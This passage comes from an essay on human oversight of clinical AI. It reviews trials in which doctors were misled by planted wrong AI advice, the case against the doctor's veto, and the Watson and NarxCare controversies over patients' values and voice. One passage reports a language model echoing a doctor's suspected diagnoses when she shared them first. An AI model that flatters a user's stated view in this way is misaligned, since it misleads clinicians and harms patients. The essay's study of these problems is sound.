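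Critics of this argument point out that software trained in rich countries may perform worse elsewhere, and that a place without doctors may have no one to notice the errors. Governments might also use the software as a reason not to train doctors, leaving poor patients permanently dependent on it while rich patients keep their doctors. Tuberculosis screening partly addresses the first worry. A suspicious X-ray leads to a laboratory test before treatment, which can catch false alarms, and a programme can also check a sample of the negative X-rays. Prescribing has no such second check unless someone adds one.

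These two worries show that someone must test the software on local patients, watch the results and be able to stop it, but not that a physician must approve each case. One physician in a distant city could do this for a whole district, which is far more feasible than putting a physician in every clinic. For the man whose tablets have run out, Utah could let software renew the prescription once, for 30 days, and require it to book him a doctor's appointment within that time.

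## Whether doctors who can overrule the system do so

Utah's first-stage reviews and the World Medical Association's physician in the loop both rely on doctors to notice and correct errors in the outputs they review. American medical boards do too. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes their federation's 2024 policy, which holds the physician accountable "for any harms that occur" through the use of AI.

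To test whether doctors overrule the system, researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice. Many followed it, though the share varied widely with the task, the doctor's experience and how the software presented its answer.

### How errors get past doctors

Suppose software misses a small tumour on a chest X-ray. A radiologist who would have found it on her own sees that the software has marked nothing, looks less carefully and misses it too. This is called automation bias. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, attributed such lapses in aviation, medicine and the military to the way people divide their attention. People with many things to watch tend not to check a machine that is usually right.

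False confirmation occurs when a doctor makes a mistake and the software makes the same one. If she mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole and the software also classifies it as harmless, she becomes more confident in her diagnosis, and nothing prompts her to look again.

Loss of skill takes longer to develop than automation bias. A doctor who leaves a task to software for months or years may get worse at it, and a trainee who has always had the software may never learn it. Either can check every output carefully and still miss errors. More time for review might reduce automation bias, but it would not help a doctor who doesn't know what to look for.

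### Trials of wrong advice

From the late 1990s, long before language models, many radiologists used software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, with disappointing results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an argument that the radiologists' reactions contributed to these results, along with the technology, which usually gets the blame. According to this argument, some radiologists relied too much on the marks or abandoned first readings that had been correct.

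In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested scores that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect in chest imaging the same year. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure in the study. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

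Language models can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how this affects doctors, using 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half the doctors.

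Bihorac describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of her muscles. The case included no such test, so a doctor who looked for the result would have had good reason to distrust the answer.

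Doctors with sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. Since both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, the gap in correct first diagnoses may have been about twice as large on the flawed ones, close to 30 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the AI was optional and that about 70% of the doctors did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how flawed advice compares with no advice.

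In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that looks up medical literature and cites it. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer and its sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

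Doctors were much less likely to resist a wrong answer when they thought a cited source supported it. In cases where the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, doctors who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer 23 times out of 25, compared with 8 out of 23 for those who thought a source supported the model. These numbers are small, and some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, requiring software to cite sources could make its errors more convincing as well as making its answers easier to check.

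Doctors may also fail to notice that a system has got worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which 48 doctors classified recorded heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% remarked unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and the failure was much more abrupt than most failures in practice, though a gradual decline might be even harder to notice.

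In two online experiments by Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute, many doctors kept following an AI's wrong classifications even after seeing patient outcomes that contradicted them, according to Khusainov (2026) on the Russian site Medical Insider. The 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. The AI told them whether each patient was likely to respond well, and after each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. In one experiment, the doctors did not recognise that the treatment had no effect.

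Other trials found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists accepted an AI error that made their reading less accurate in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low mainly because the model was wrong in just 120 observations. The pathologists accepted its error in about one in ten of those, which was still far better than the radiologists did with the mammograms.

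Orson Xu and colleagues also found doctors fairly resistant to AI errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice about skin disease misled lay people but that primary care doctors tended to catch it. Xu's explanation is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the AI to form their initial opinion. The doctors had a harder task, so the comparison is only rough.

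Some doctors make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. For *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?* (2017), Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors, nurses, managers and IT staff at four Italian hospitals. Some clinicians feared that decision support would reduce their autonomy or that others would use it against them in court. Where staff felt more in control of the system, they complained about its interface instead. Fear of lawsuits may now encourage doctors to follow the system. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that these doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In a trial described in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), exhausted emergency doctors stopped opening the software as their shifts went on.

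### When doctor and software make the same mistake

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, drew attention to false confirmation because it is hard to detect. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), replying to an earlier article by Rosenbacke's group, published counts of how often it occurred in an experiment where 109 clinicians judged whether images of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. At least two weeks later, the clinicians judged the same images again, this time with software that gave a diagnosis and explained it.

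| First diagnosis and software's diagnosis | Cases | Doctor right after seeing the software's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 795 |
| Doctor wrong, software right | 359 | 199 |
| Doctor right, software wrong | 146 | 82 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 |
| All cases | 1,508 | 1,095 |

When the doctor and the software were both wrong, the doctor kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of 150 cases. These false confirmations made up 8.7% of all decisions, within Rosenbacke and colleagues' estimate of 5% to 30%. The range is wide because false confirmation requires both to be wrong. If a doctor errs in 30% of cases and the software in 20%, and their errors are unrelated, both will err in 6%. To reach 30%, each would have to be wrong more than half the time, or their errors would have to coincide much more often than chance predicts. Here, both were wrong in 150 cases, compared with the 100 expected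 by chance, presumably because some moles are hard for both doctors and software to diagnose.

The doctors had already made these 131 mistakes, so the software did not cause them, though it failed to prevent them. Its agreement could do further harm if it stopped a doctor from taking a biopsy or asking a colleague, but the experiment did not measure whether this happened.

Rosenbacke and colleagues had also argued that the best clinicians lose accuracy when they use AI. Wies and colleagues found that the 15 best clinicians made 26 mistakes alone and 38 with the software, while the 20 weakest improved from 145 mistakes to 99. But people who do exceptionally well in one session usually do a little worse in the next, so the software may not explain the best clinicians' whole decline.

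Explanations made little difference to how often the clinicians wrongly overruled the software. When they judged the images with software that gave no reasons, they rejected its correct diagnosis in favour of their own mistake in 170 of 359 cases, compared with 160 when it gave explanations. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, citing Rosenbacke's research, report that explanations also do not meaningfully reduce false confirmation, in which the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. A review by Rosenbacke (2025) found that clinicians trust AI more when its output comes with an explanation, sometimes too much. In Xu's study, doctors did best when they saw a prediction without an explanation. These findings are a problem for treating explainability as the main safeguard, since a plausible explanation of a shared mistake gives the doctor another reason to believe it.

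A language model can also agree with a doctor because she has told it what she thinks. Bihorac reports a trial by Everett and colleagues in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases. In an analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's suspected diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given her list first, but the lists overlapped completely in only 3% when the AI answered first. A doctor who shares her suspicion before asking for a second opinion may therefore learn less from the AI's agreement than she thinks.

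### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared examinations that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

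If the AI caused this fall, even a short period of use can weaken a doctor's ability to work without it. But the study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain some of the difference. It also did not test whether the doctors had become worse at catching the AI's errors, though that seems likely if they had become worse at seeing polyps.

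Learners may be more vulnerable than experienced doctors. Bihorac describes a trial that randomised 496 Chinese medical students and analysed 389 of them. It compared an AI that gave answers on request, an AI that only asked students to explain their reasoning, and no AI. A week after losing access, students tried to diagnose a single difficult case. Of those who had begun with the questioning AI, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. Students who could ask for answers therefore did no worse than those without AI, but they learned less than they could have.

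### The case against the doctor's veto

An obvious response to these results is to make doctors check more carefully. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, argues more radically that having humans correct AI's errors is likely to make its performance worse. The essay's lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, helped devise the four models of the doctor-patient relationship. He and his colleagues limit their claim to cognitive work, by which they mean gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

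As an argument for removing the doctor's veto, their position needs four premises:

1. On the task in question, AI alone does better than doctors alone.
2. AI alone also does better than a doctor who can change its answer.
3. Doing better in these comparisons means better health for patients.
4. Nothing else that the veto protects is worth the health it costs.

The second premise is plausible because a doctor with a veto can reject the AI's right answers as well as correct its errors. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Together they are right in *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases. They do better than the AI alone only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*.

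Letting a doctor overrule the AI improves results only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one when the AI is right 90% of the time, and more than 49 times as likely when it is right 98% of the time. A veto that improves results today can therefore make them worse after the software improves, even if the doctor's judgment is as good as before.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors overruled the model both rightly and wrongly. The model was right in 644 of 736 cases and wrong in 92. The doctors corrected 31 of those errors, about a third. But they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the cases where the model was right, mostly because they stuck to their own mistake. The model alone was right in 87.5% of cases, about five points more than the doctors who used it.

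### What the comparisons measured

The first premise has strong support for written and simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight comparisons from 2024 to 2026, and AI did better than doctors in all of them. Tu and colleagues, for example, had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either a doctor or a Google model by text. The model's leading diagnosis was right in 78% of cases and the doctors' in 66%. Liévin and colleagues used actors to test care over several visits. The model's overall management plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases and the doctors' in 72%. The doctors were not used to treating patients by typed messages, which probably lowered their scores. But most of the models tested are now well behind the best, so the advantage of AI on such tasks has probably grown.

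Emanuel and colleagues support the second premise with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that in these experiments, adding a human made results worse where the AI was better and improved them where the human was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

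Individual studies show similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. A second trial by Goh's group in 2025 tested how 92 doctors would manage patients. McDuff and colleagues (2025) used difficult cases from a medical journal and counted whether the right diagnosis was among the first ten. The table compares their results with those of the two skin studies. The figures for AI alone in Chanda's study, and all those from Wies and colleagues, come from adding up the published counts.

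| Study | Task | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management, 5 written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis, 302 written cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Wies and colleagues, 2024 | Melanoma or mole, from images | 66% | 73% | 80% |
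| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on skin disease | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In every row, doctors with AI scored higher than doctors alone and lower than AI alone. Their lead over doctors alone was not statistically significant in the 2024 trial, and their gap with AI alone was negligible in the 2025 management trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett's trial also did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone. The second premise is therefore well supported for tests of this kind. However, these doctors could consult the AI or ignore it. If a hospital instead let the AI's answer stand unless a doctor had a specific reason to object, doctors might reject fewer right answers.

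The third premise is much weaker. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same facts, and its author has already decided which facts to include. In the earlier blood-thinner example, the most important fact, the ibuprofen, was not in any record. A doctor who learns something the software doesn't know will correct more of its errors than one who has only the same information. Emanuel and colleagues also appeal to chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers, but in chess the computer can see everything its human teammate can.

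Some evidence comes from real patients. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave a model and doctors the text of 76 real emergency cases, and the model reached the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of them, against 55.3% for the doctors. The answers did not affect treatment. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that in a comparison from virtual urgent care, the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had chosen simple complaints. The most direct evidence of a benefit comes from a narrow task with a measurable target. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients with standard care took more than 56.

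In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which judges care by its outcomes as well as its processes. A correct diagnosis helps, but the patient may still not get the scan or take the tablets. Accuracy scores also count every error equally. In Chanda's study, the doctors' changes lost 67 right answers and gained 31, so they would have been worth making if the errors they prevented were, on average, more than 2.2 times as harmful as those they introduced.

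The fourth premise is about values, and none of the results listed for the eight comparisons measures whether a treatment suited what the patient cared about. An AI could match an expert's answers perfectly and still recommend a blood thinner to a woman who feared bleeding far more than a stroke. This is a better argument for giving the patient a veto than for giving the doctor one, because a doctor who overrules good advice out of habit serves neither the patient's health nor her values.

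Two of the essay's four authors have a stake in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Doctors have an interest too. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied by asking whether people would really want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. Many wouldn't, but this does not show that a doctor would treat them better.

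Where all four premises hold, a hospital should stop letting doctors change individual results. The objection then shows that a doctor need not approve every case, but it is not an argument against the kind of control the medical director had in the eye clinic.

### Systems that question the doctor

When doctors can overrule the software, the aim is for them to correct more of its errors without rejecting more of its right answers. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second system that asks questions instead of giving advice. It would look for the weakest evidence for the doctor's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing tests that might change the result.

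In their example, a 40-year-old man had back pain that spread to both legs when he walked and eased when he rested. A decision support system estimated a 28% chance that surgery would help, so the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy. The pain continued, and a physiotherapist there suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms. A reflection machine might have asked the surgeon at the start why the leg pain eased when the man rested.

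Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, explain why such help might work better than a recommendation. They argue that most decision support gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their judgement. It may also give the same prediction for two patients whose measurements match at one moment, even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Asking how the patient has changed since yesterday would direct the doctor to that difference.

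Haselager and colleagues had not tested their proposal on doctors, and the back-pain case shows only that a good question would have helped in one instance. The Chinese trial supports the general idea, but it tested what students learned, not whether doctors caught errors. Questions also take time, and a system that always presents arguments against the doctor's decision could lead her to abandon a correct one. A proper trial would have to count both the wrong decisions doctors corrected and the correct ones they abandoned.

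### Committing to a view first

Many writers recommend that doctors record their own view before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues found that people deferred more when they saw an explanation before forming an opinion, which supports this advice. However, two randomised experiments found no clear benefit. In Everett's trial, doctors scored 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. In the heart-sound experiment, recording a view first did not improve performance. In its last stage, where the AI was always wrong, doctors who recorded their view first scored 52% and the others scored 65%.

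Recording the doctor's first view is still useful, because without it an auditor can't tell whether she agreed with the software or copied it, and so can't count false confirmations. This is the better reason for the provisional note in the blood-thinner specification. Everett's results suggest that the doctor should not show the note to a language model before it answers.

### Showing uncertainty

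There is better evidence for warning doctors about which answers to distrust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers again planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

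The researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three other language models, not from ChatGPT's own confidence. That was probably wise, since Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models can give a patient unlike any in their training data the same confidence score as a textbook case. But the method may work less well outside the trial. The other models were unlikely to share an error that a researcher had planted, but models trained on similar texts may make the same natural errors, and the light would then be green. The trial also gave doctors the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

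### Time and training

The evidence for allotting more time is indirect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list time among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. Yet the doctors in Qazi's study had more than twelve minutes for each case, with no patients waiting, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a trial in which certified software saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate. Managers could use the time saved to have difficult cases reviewed carefully or to book more patients.

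Training in AI has not solved the problem either. All of Qazi's doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but not how much the training helped. Shorter interventions may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the influence of biased AI, though its participants were lay people doing a simulated medical task.

Knowledge of medicine may help doctors catch an AI's errors more than knowledge of AI does. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study of general practitioners, found that only 10% rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses. Those who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining the skin, did better. They may have differed in other ways, but practice at examining skin would plausibly help a doctor recognise a wrong diagnosis. If so, hospitals that want doctors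 to catch the AI's errors should have them diagnose some patients without it and check their accuracy.

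## The patient's share of control

Practice at diagnosis may help doctors catch more of an AI system's errors. But a doctor who caught every error could still lead a patient towards a goal the patient doesn't share, for example by pressing a blood thinner on a woman who fears bleeding more than a stroke. Whether doctors' control is enough therefore depends on how patients' own reasons are brought into the decision, and on what patients can do when those reasons are left out.

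### Rankings with a goal built in

IBM's Watson for Oncology read a cancer patient's record, let the doctor correct the details, and marked each possible treatment green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It ranked the treatments by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer coming back. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that such a system could return medicine to paternalism. Some patients would give up months of life to avoid the side effects of chemotherapy, but Watson ranked their options the same way as for patients who wanted to live as long as possible. The list did not show that its order depended on a value judgment, so doctor and patient could mistake the ranking for the correct answer to a medical question.

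Patients could still discuss the list with their doctors afterwards, and Watson gave information on each treatment's side effects. McDougall thinks this is too late, because respect for autonomy requires the ranking to be based on the patient's values. She has a point, since a patient would need to be determined to get a treatment reconsidered once it was in the red section.

Her remedy is value-flexible design, in which the software's ranking changes with each patient's values. Earlier work on building values into software had mostly looked for values shared by a whole community. In the blood-thinner example, the 79-year-old woman would tell the software how many times worse she considers a serious bleed than a stroke, and it would recommend the drug only if her answer was below the break-even value of 2.

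The arithmetic is easy, but the woman may have no such number in mind. Her view also changed when her doctor pointed out that living alone makes a stroke worse too, so a number typed in the waiting room would have recorded only her first reaction. She might care most about staying in her own home, which the software didn't ask about. McDougall also suggests that a well-designed system could prompt doctor and patient to discuss the goals of treatment, which seems a better use for it than collecting numbers. Language models might draw out values less rigidly than a form. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (2025) explored whether GPT-4 could imitate different styles of doctor-patient communication.

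Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, overlooked how large data sets could personalise treatment, and failed to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) later revisited the exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. Di Nucci is right that Watson only gave advice, but the trials that gave doctors wrong advice suggest that they often follow it. More data could show how well a drug works in people like a particular patient, but not whether she would give up comfort to live longer.

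*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) doubts that confining software to medical facts and leaving the values to people would remove the need to justify its output to patients. Somebody must still decide, for instance, how small a risk has to be before the software reports it as "low". McDougall's argument applies to any system that ranks treatments by a fixed goal, not only to Watson, which ran into various problems in routine use according to *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* (2024).

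### What enters the NarxCare score

Clinicians can also give a score more weight than a patient's account of herself. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio examine this in NarxCare, a system that American doctors and pharmacists consult before they supply opioids. NarxCare calculates scores from prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. More than 20 states use it, according to the *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* published by its maker, Bamboo Health.

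Each patient has separate Narx Scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, each ranging from 000 to 999. The last digit is the number of current prescriptions. The first two digits depend on how many people prescribed the drugs, how many pharmacies dispensed them, how strong they were and whether they overlapped. Bamboo Health gives recent prescriptions more weight. An overdose risk score uses ten inputs to compare the patient's record with those of people who died of an accidental overdose. About 90% of patients score below 400 on it.

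The critics and the company disagree about NarxCare's inputs. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, relying on a 2022 article by Oliva, write that a history of sexual assault, a criminal record and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy all raise a patient's score. Bamboo Health replies that NarxCare has never contained criminal records or sexual assault histories and uses only data from the monitoring programmes. Its technical document, *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), also describes the system as an analysis of those data. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, used this document to build their own version of the overdose score, and they list doses, prescribers and pharmacies as the inputs. The case against NarxCare should therefore not rest on the disputed inputs.

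Even undisputed data can mislead. A patient with a complicated illness may see several specialists and use several pharmacies, and so look like someone who goes from doctor to doctor to collect drugs. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study in which 20% of the patients flagged for this behaviour had cancer.

### How accurate the score is

Wang and colleagues tested their reconstruction on California's monitoring data and on a national database of insurance claims. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, was between 0.01 and 0.32. Bamboo Health had reported 0.75 for its own model.

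High precision is hard to achieve when an outcome is rare. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 patients have a problem with opioids, and that a score flags 6 of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 patients wrongly, so its precision would be about 11%, meaning that about 11% of the patients it flagged would have a problem. In the Californian data, about 1% of patients had the outcome.

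The comparison with Bamboo Health's figure is not a fair test of NarxCare because the two studies measured different outcomes. The company compared more than 5,000 people who died of overdoses with 500,000 who did not, while Wang and colleagues looked for treatment for opioid addiction in one data set and diagnoses of opioid-related harm in the other. They don't claim NarxCare's scores are wrong. The gap could come from undisclosed inputs, undocumented preparation of the data, or a flaw in the original test that inflated its results. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wang and colleagues mainly object that nobody independent can check. Bamboo Health says it gives its clients the inputs and their weights.

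Other evidence is mixed. Bamboo Health cites a peer-reviewed study as validation. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* (2026) reports that such scores have had limited independent validation, and that in one frequently cited study a monitoring programme's narcotic score agreed only fairly well with a World Health Organization screening test. The review also reports that building monitoring data into medical records led doctors to consult the data more often and can reduce dangerous combinations of opioids and sedatives. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100* (Khan, Emara and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,424 patients who had a hip replacement. Those with overdose scores above 100 before surgery improved less and were less satisfied a year later. The score therefore carries some information, but these patients may simply have been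 in worse pain already, which would be a reason to treat their pain.

Bamboo Health maintains that the overdose score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. But knowing that a patient resembles people who died of one seems useful to a doctor only as a warning. The distinction matters for regulation because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that produces a risk score for a condition as a medical device. According to Wang and colleagues, NarxCare has nevertheless avoided review before sale. The Center for U.S. Policy, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare misbranded (*Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market*, Becker's Hospital Review).

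### Doctors who decide but feel they must comply

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was waiting at an Indiana hospital for a scan before a hip replacement when she told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she recalls that he replied, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

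Bamboo Health states that nobody should use its risk scores as the sole reason for refusing a drug, and its page for patients tells clinicians to discuss concerns with a patient before changing a prescription. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, following Oliva, argue that clinicians who prescribe opioids despite a high score expose themselves to legal liability and may lose their licence. Refusing is much safer for the clinician. If the patient then turns to street drugs or dies by suicide, the software's users may still judge it a success because prescriptions fell.

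This differs from ordinary automation bias because the doctor may think the score is wrong and follow it anyway. Fear of liability gives doctors a reason to take less responsibility for their decisions, when it should make them take more. Better training would not help, since the doctor already sees the problem. A state could help by making clear that documenting a reason for departing from a score protects the prescriber.

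It is uncertain how common this pressure is. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio quote clinicians who worry that fear of criminal charges may prevent them from giving compassionate care, but these quotes don't show how often clinicians refuse to prescribe.

### How patients' reasons fail to reach the decision

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wronging people as knowers. In one form, prejudice leads listeners to believe someone less than they should, as when a doctor discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In another, people lack the concepts to describe what is happening to them, as new mothers did before doctors recognised postpartum depression.

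Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways patients' reasons may be left out of decisions about their care, and argue that NarxCare encourages the first. A high score makes a patient seem untrustworthy, so her objection that the score is wrong carries little weight. Better data would not fully solve this because only she can report some of the relevant facts, such as how the pain affects her day.

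- Clinicians treat the patient as a source of data and not as someone with something to tell them. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue around the womb, because of a high score and without hearing her side. It later emerged that her record included drugs for her pet.
- Patients lose confidence. Someone whom doctors have disbelieved several times may come to doubt that she has anything useful to say, and may become worse at saying it.
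- Patients silence themselves. They could explain their situation perfectly well, but they expect the doctor to dismiss it, so they confirm or deny symptoms and keep the rest back. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this testimonial smothering.

The two authors infer from this that the tracking condition fails, because a reason that never enters the system cannot change what it does. Even if NarxCare calculated every score correctly and the doctor had the right to ignore it, the clinic, rules and software together would fail to track the patient's reasons. They would also fail to track the doctor's reasons if she were afraid to act on her own judgement.

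The inference is sound, but it doesn't show how often patients' reasons are left out. Two sets of studies offer some evidence. Clinicians told Leichtling and co-authors in 2017 that they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying monitoring profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Hildebran and co-authors reported that when clinicians saw such information, they often ended the conversation or did not share what they had seen. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio present both findings as evidence about risk scores, but the passage they quote from Leichtling's group refers to monitoring profiles, so the underlying record could have had the same effect without any score.

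Journalists reported the two women's stories, which show that such cases happen but not how often. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio offer no evidence from NarxCare patients for the loss of confidence or the self-silencing. They write that the first is "easy to imagine" and the second "not too far-fetched to assume". Both are plausible, and researchers could test them by interviewing patients with high scores.

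Some patients conceal how many opioids they take, and a doctor who believed everyone would harm those patients. A patient suffers an injustice only if she is believed less than she deserves, and her dispensing record is relevant to how much she deserves to be believed. A doctor can fairly ask a patient why she used four pharmacies and check her answer, but discharging her without asking is unfair even if her score is accurate.

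Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that the problem is smaller in fields such as radiology, where much of the information comes from images. They also warn that inviting patients to help design software does not guarantee them any control, because designers may collect patients' views and use only those that suit existing plans.

### Patients who help to interpret the output

Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, want patients to help interpret an AI system's output. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which reasoners are "fellow workers" who listen to one another and accept a valid point whoever makes it. In shared decision-making, doctors usually ask patients for their values and preferences. Salloch and Eriksen think that patients without medical training can also contribute facts and expose weak reasoning.

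The 79-year-old woman could ask her doctor what the software knows about her. The doctor would have to go through the record to answer, and the patient might notice that it lists a migraine as a stroke and leaves out ibuprofen.

Salloch and Eriksen expect patients' questions to reduce automation bias. They cite research showing that people reason in a more balanced way when they know they will have to justify themselves but don't know what kind of reasons they will need. Warning doctors about automation bias has had little success on its own, so they suggest that software display the relevant data beside its recommendation and that hospitals make it normal for patients to join in the reasoning. This approach needs a trial, because a frightened patient may ask nothing and a doctor can answer fluently without checking anything.

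Salloch and Eriksen would also have patients and clinicians advise designers. One clinician who tried out a tool for shared decision-making doubted that patients could grasp the concept of uncertainty. Salloch and Eriksen point out that this is a factual claim one could test by talking to patients. They are similarly cautious about a finding that patients value explanations of medical AI less than professionals assume, especially when weighed against accuracy. Patients may not want a technical account of how the software reached its result, but still want to know that experts labelled its training data or that designers set it to avoid missed cases.

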